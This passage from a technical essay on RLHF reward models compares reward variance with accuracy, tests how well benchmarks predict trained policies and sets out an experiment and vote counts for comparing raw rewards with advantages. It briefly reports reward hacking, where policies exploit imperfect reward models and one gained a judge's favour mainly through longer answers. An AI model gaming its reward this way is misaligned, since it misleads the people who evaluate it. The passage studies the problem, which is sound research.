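| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

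They then trained the policy with RLOO for six passes through the prompts, with three runs for each reward. The compressed version of ArmoRM raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes, one of the trained reward models did better than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM defined the target. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed because of reward hacking.

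After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true quality was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. A simple average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

These correlations cover only six reward models, and much of the negative correlation comes from the artificially compressed one, which has perfect accuracy but the lowest variance. Among the five trained models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers fall together, so either could explain why the policy learned faster with some models than with others. Only the compressed model separates the two. The experiment shows convincingly that a policy can learn slowly from an accurate reward model, but it is weaker evidence about how often this happens with ordinary reward models.

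A further experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The best reward model depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4. Training with it produced the largest rise in the reward model's own score but not the largest rise in true quality, so high variance does not make up for low accuracy.

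Multiplying all the scores by a constant c multiplies the reward variance by c². Razin and colleagues warn that this scaling also amplifies sampling noise, and it did not change their results in preliminary tests. When scores are on a common scale, low variance means the reward model separates rare answers well and likely ones poorly, and multiplying every score by the same constant cannot correct this.

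These results don't favour advantages over raw rewards, because subtracting V(x) changes neither accuracy nor reward variance, and a baseline has no effect with the exact gradients that the theorems assume. But they matter for methods that narrow the gaps between answers' scores. For a pair of answers that people split 73 to 27 on, the Advantage Model's bounding losses cut the reward variance of a 50/50 policy from 0.25 to 0.12, which could slow training even if calibration improves.

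### How well benchmarks predict trained policies

Reward-model benchmarks mostly measure A/B accuracy or something close to it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, it tests whether a reward model scores the one correct answer above three wrong ones. In the sixth, several answers are equally right, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow, so the benchmark also checks that the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. A prompt offset changes none of these results, because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount.

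They tested whether the benchmark predicts how well a reward model performs in two uses. For best-of-16 sampling, 113 reward models each chose from 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose across seven tasks. Best-of-16 sampling is close to the benchmark's own task, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this kind of sampling. It can't distinguish raw rewards from advantages either.

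The benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. Very low benchmark scores predicted weaker policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar policies. These scored roughly the same as a comparable model trained with DPO, which scored 60.3. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint over a range of settings, which would hide differences in how fast the policies learned.

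Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. These models came from a different parent model than the policy or were trained on a different mix of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model. This fits the theorem that different policies need different reward models.

In an older study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found accuracy more useful. For their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They collected 12,190 votes over six days. Of the measures based on human preferences, A/B accuracy best predicted a policy's standing. The correlation reached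 0.80 when they counted mainly the categories in which a reward model was weakest. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

The study's training method helps explain why accuracy did so well. Each reward model ranked 16 answers to every prompt. The top answer became the preferred one, an answer from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one, and DPO trained on the pairs. Only the order of the answers mattered, so small gaps between rewards could not slow training as they do in policy-gradient methods. Raw rewards and advantages from one scorer would therefore have produced identical pairs, so the study could not have detected an effect of subtracting the expected value, even though it ended in human votes.

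Later results with reinforcement learning are mixed:

- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and GRPO. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, whereas accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy, and that a reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more.
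- *R-Align* (2026) compared two language models that served as reward models and had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily with both, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed.
- *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives each ranking error a weight according to the harm it does in policy-gradient training. The weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

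A benchmark that resembles the training task can therefore help in choosing a reward model, but none of these benchmarks can show whether to subtract an expected value from the model's scores.

### Correlations that mix prompts

Some evaluations correlate a scorer's outputs with quality labels over all prompts at once. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this correlation can be misleading, although it seems suitable as a test because, unlike A/B accuracy, it changes when a developer subtracts each prompt's mean score.

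The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. A language model, GPT-5, scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The answer GPT-5 scored highest was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Choosing that answer each time achieved 21% of the improvement in quality that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, a measure Landesberg calls recovery.

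Most of the variation lay between prompts, 74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the labels, so the overall correlation was high mainly because the judge and the labels agreed about which prompts had good answers. Centring the judge's scores on each prompt would lower the overall correlation to 0.27 × √0.19 = 0.12, but the judge would still pick the same answers. Comparing raw and centred scores by overall correlation would therefore show a large advantage for raw scores that is unrelated to A/B choices.

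Adjusting the scores with an increasing curve fitted to the labels had the opposite effect. Across five judges, it raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and left recovery almost unchanged. Adding deliberately bad answers to the test raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. A test of raw rewards against advantages should therefore use the kind of answers the policy writes during training.

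### A fair experiment

A developer can measure the effect of subtracting the expected value by training one ordinary reward model and deriving both kinds of score from it. If the advantage scorer were trained separately, other differences between the two scorers could also affect the results. The developer can test the other ingredients separately with a second scorer, trained on the same comparisons but with bounding losses. In the table, a prompt's level is the mean score that the ordinary reward model gives to a fixed set of reference answers from the starting policy.

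| Arm | Gaps between answers | Level of each prompt | Compare with | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Raw | Ordinary | Ordinary | – | – |
| B. Centred | Ordinary | Zero | A | Subtraction |
| C. Rescaled | Ordinary, multiplied by one constant | Ordinary | A | Narrower gaps |
| D. Bounded | From the second scorer | Ordinary | C | Bounding beyond simple rescaling |
| E. Bounded and centred | From the second scorer | Zero | D | Subtraction with bounded gaps |

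The constant in arm C should give the same average reward variance as arm D. Otherwise, a difference between them might only reflect a stronger or weaker KL penalty. Arm E is the closest to the Advantage Model, which has so far been compared only with an equivalent of arm A.

All arms need the same starting policy, prompts and total computation, including the computation used to generate the reference answers. The prompts should cover several kinds of task whose mean scores differ clearly, because otherwise there is little for the subtraction to remove. The reward should not be divided by a running standard deviation, because that would give arms A and B different effective KL penalties.

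A poorly trained critic makes centring look more useful than it is. Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, as is usual, can bias the comparison in the other direction. The copy begins with roughly the right predictions in arm A, but in arm B it predicts about 5.5 on a coding prompt whose centred rewards average zero. The developer should therefore fit each critic to its own arm's rewards before the policy starts to change, give every arm the same tuning budget, and report how accurate the critics are on each kind of task.

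RLOO provides a check on the code. Its leave-one-out baseline cancels every prompt offset, so with the same random seed, arms A and B should produce the same policy apart from rounding. If they don't, some other step in the pipeline treats the two rewards differently.

Developers should also compare policies at the same KL distance from the starting model. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given true quality with less KL divergence, although those trained with reward models that produced higher reward variance often reached it sooner. Which kind of score does better may therefore depend on whether the policies are compared after equal training or at equal KL distance. Developers should report both comparisons and choose the checkpoints by a rule fixed in advance.

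One training run per arm isn't enough, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce policies of different quality. Suppose the true share of votes for arm B varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With one pair, even unlimited votes would leave an uncertainty of about ±4 points. Using five pairs would reduce the standard error due to this variation from 2 points to 0.9.

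Finally, people should compare the answers of arms A and B directly, in random order and without knowing which policy wrote which. Peng and colleagues instead compared each policy with the supervised model. When all the policies are of similar quality, this indirect method needs about four times as many votes for the same precision. It requires two comparisons, and each needs twice the votes because subtracting one result from the other adds their variances.

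### How many votes the comparison needs

Frick and colleagues' nine policies had Chatbot Arena ratings between 1172 and 1216. On the usual Elo scale, the best would win about 56% of the time against the worst. Two versions of one reward model will probably differ less than nine separately built ones, so a 54% win rate is a fairly optimistic target for a comparison of raw rewards and advantages.

Let n be the number of decisive votes, meaning votes that aren't ties. Detecting a true share of 54% against 50%, with a two-sided 5% significance test and an 80% chance of success, takes

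n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.54 × 0.46)]² / 0.04² ≈ 1,225.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If three-quarters of comparisons are ties, as in GPT-4's verdicts on the Advantage Model, collecting 1,225 decisive votes takes about 4,900 comparisons. The required number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the lead.

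| True share of decisive votes | Decisive votes needed | Comparisons needed if 75% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 54% | 1,225 | 4,900 |
| 56% | 540 | 2,170 |
| 60% | 195 | 780 |

Frick and colleagues collected about 190 votes for each pair of models, enough on their own to detect a share of about 60% of votes for one model. They got more precise ratings by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. Detecting a 54% share in the four contrasts in the table of arms would take 19,600 comparisons, more than their whole study collected.

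If people had to choose, and chose at random in the 75% of comparisons that are near-ties, the winning side's share of votes would fall from 54% to 51%. Detecting that smaller lead would take about 19,600 comparisons, instead of 4,900 with ties allowed.

Results by task type also need larger samples. If the developer splits 1,225 decisive votes equally among four kinds of task, each kind gets about 306, enough to detect a share of 58%. Detecting a share of 54% within each kind would take 1,225 votes per kind, and more to correct for running four tests.

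The formula assumes independent votes. Five people who judge the same two answers don't supply five independent votes on the policies, because they all see the same lucky phrase or the same factual mistake. If the correlation between votes on one prompt is ρ and each prompt gets m votes, the required number of votes grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five decisive votes per prompt and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the experiment needs about 2,700 decisive votes instead of 1,225. One vote on each of many prompts is therefore more efficient than many votes on a few. Votes by the same labeler can also be correlated, for example if that person always prefers shorter answers.

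The analysis has to account for this grouping. Landesberg calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts with all their answers, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resampled both prompts and training seeds in one of their experiments. Variation between training seeds also increases the sample size needed. With five pairs of runs and the 2-point variation assumed above, detecting 54% takes about 2,000 independent decisive votes, and somewhat more if the developer has to estimate that variation from the same five pairs.

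### Replacing human judges with language models

Language models could supply thousands of judgments cheaply, but the quality of those judgments varies widely. Landesberg compared five judges that scored answers one at a time on 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
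| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The reference labels were stored scores from an earlier evaluation, not new human votes. A judge that shares the labels' mistakes would look better than it is. The study also didn't train any policies.

Part of the problem was the scoring format. In the main study, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to both answers in 67% of pairs of similar answers. When Landesberg showed it both answers and asked which was better, ties on a separate set of 7,000 pairs fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Direct comparison seems the better format for an A/B test of two policies. Individual scores can work better for choosing among four answers, since they beat full rounds of pairwise comparisons in a stricter test that accounted for the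 computation used.

A judge can also rank models well even if it often disagrees with people about individual answers. In the tests by Frick and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with 68% of decisive human votes, yet its ranking of 20 language models correlated at 0.96 with the human ranking. Those 20 models differed from each other far more than two policies trained on versions of the same reward would.

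If a judge agrees with people 68% of the time and its errors favour neither policy, a true share of 54% shows up as

0.54 × 0.68 + 0.46 × 0.32 = 51.4%.

Detecting that takes about 9,500 decisive verdicts, which is feasible with a language model as the judge. But a judge that favours one policy's style by 2 points for reasons people don't share would produce a larger apparent effect than the real one, and more verdicts would only make the wrong result look more certain. For example, the 7-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* seemed to raise the policy's score from Arena-Hard's language-model judge mainly by making answers longer.

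A developer can correct for such a bias by having people judge a random sample of the same pairs and measuring how far the judge's verdicts differ from theirs. At 68% agreement, however, the correlation between the two sets of verdicts is about 0.36, so even unlimited verdicts from the judge would reduce the number of human votes needed by only 0.36², or 13%. At 80% agreement, the reduction would be 36%.
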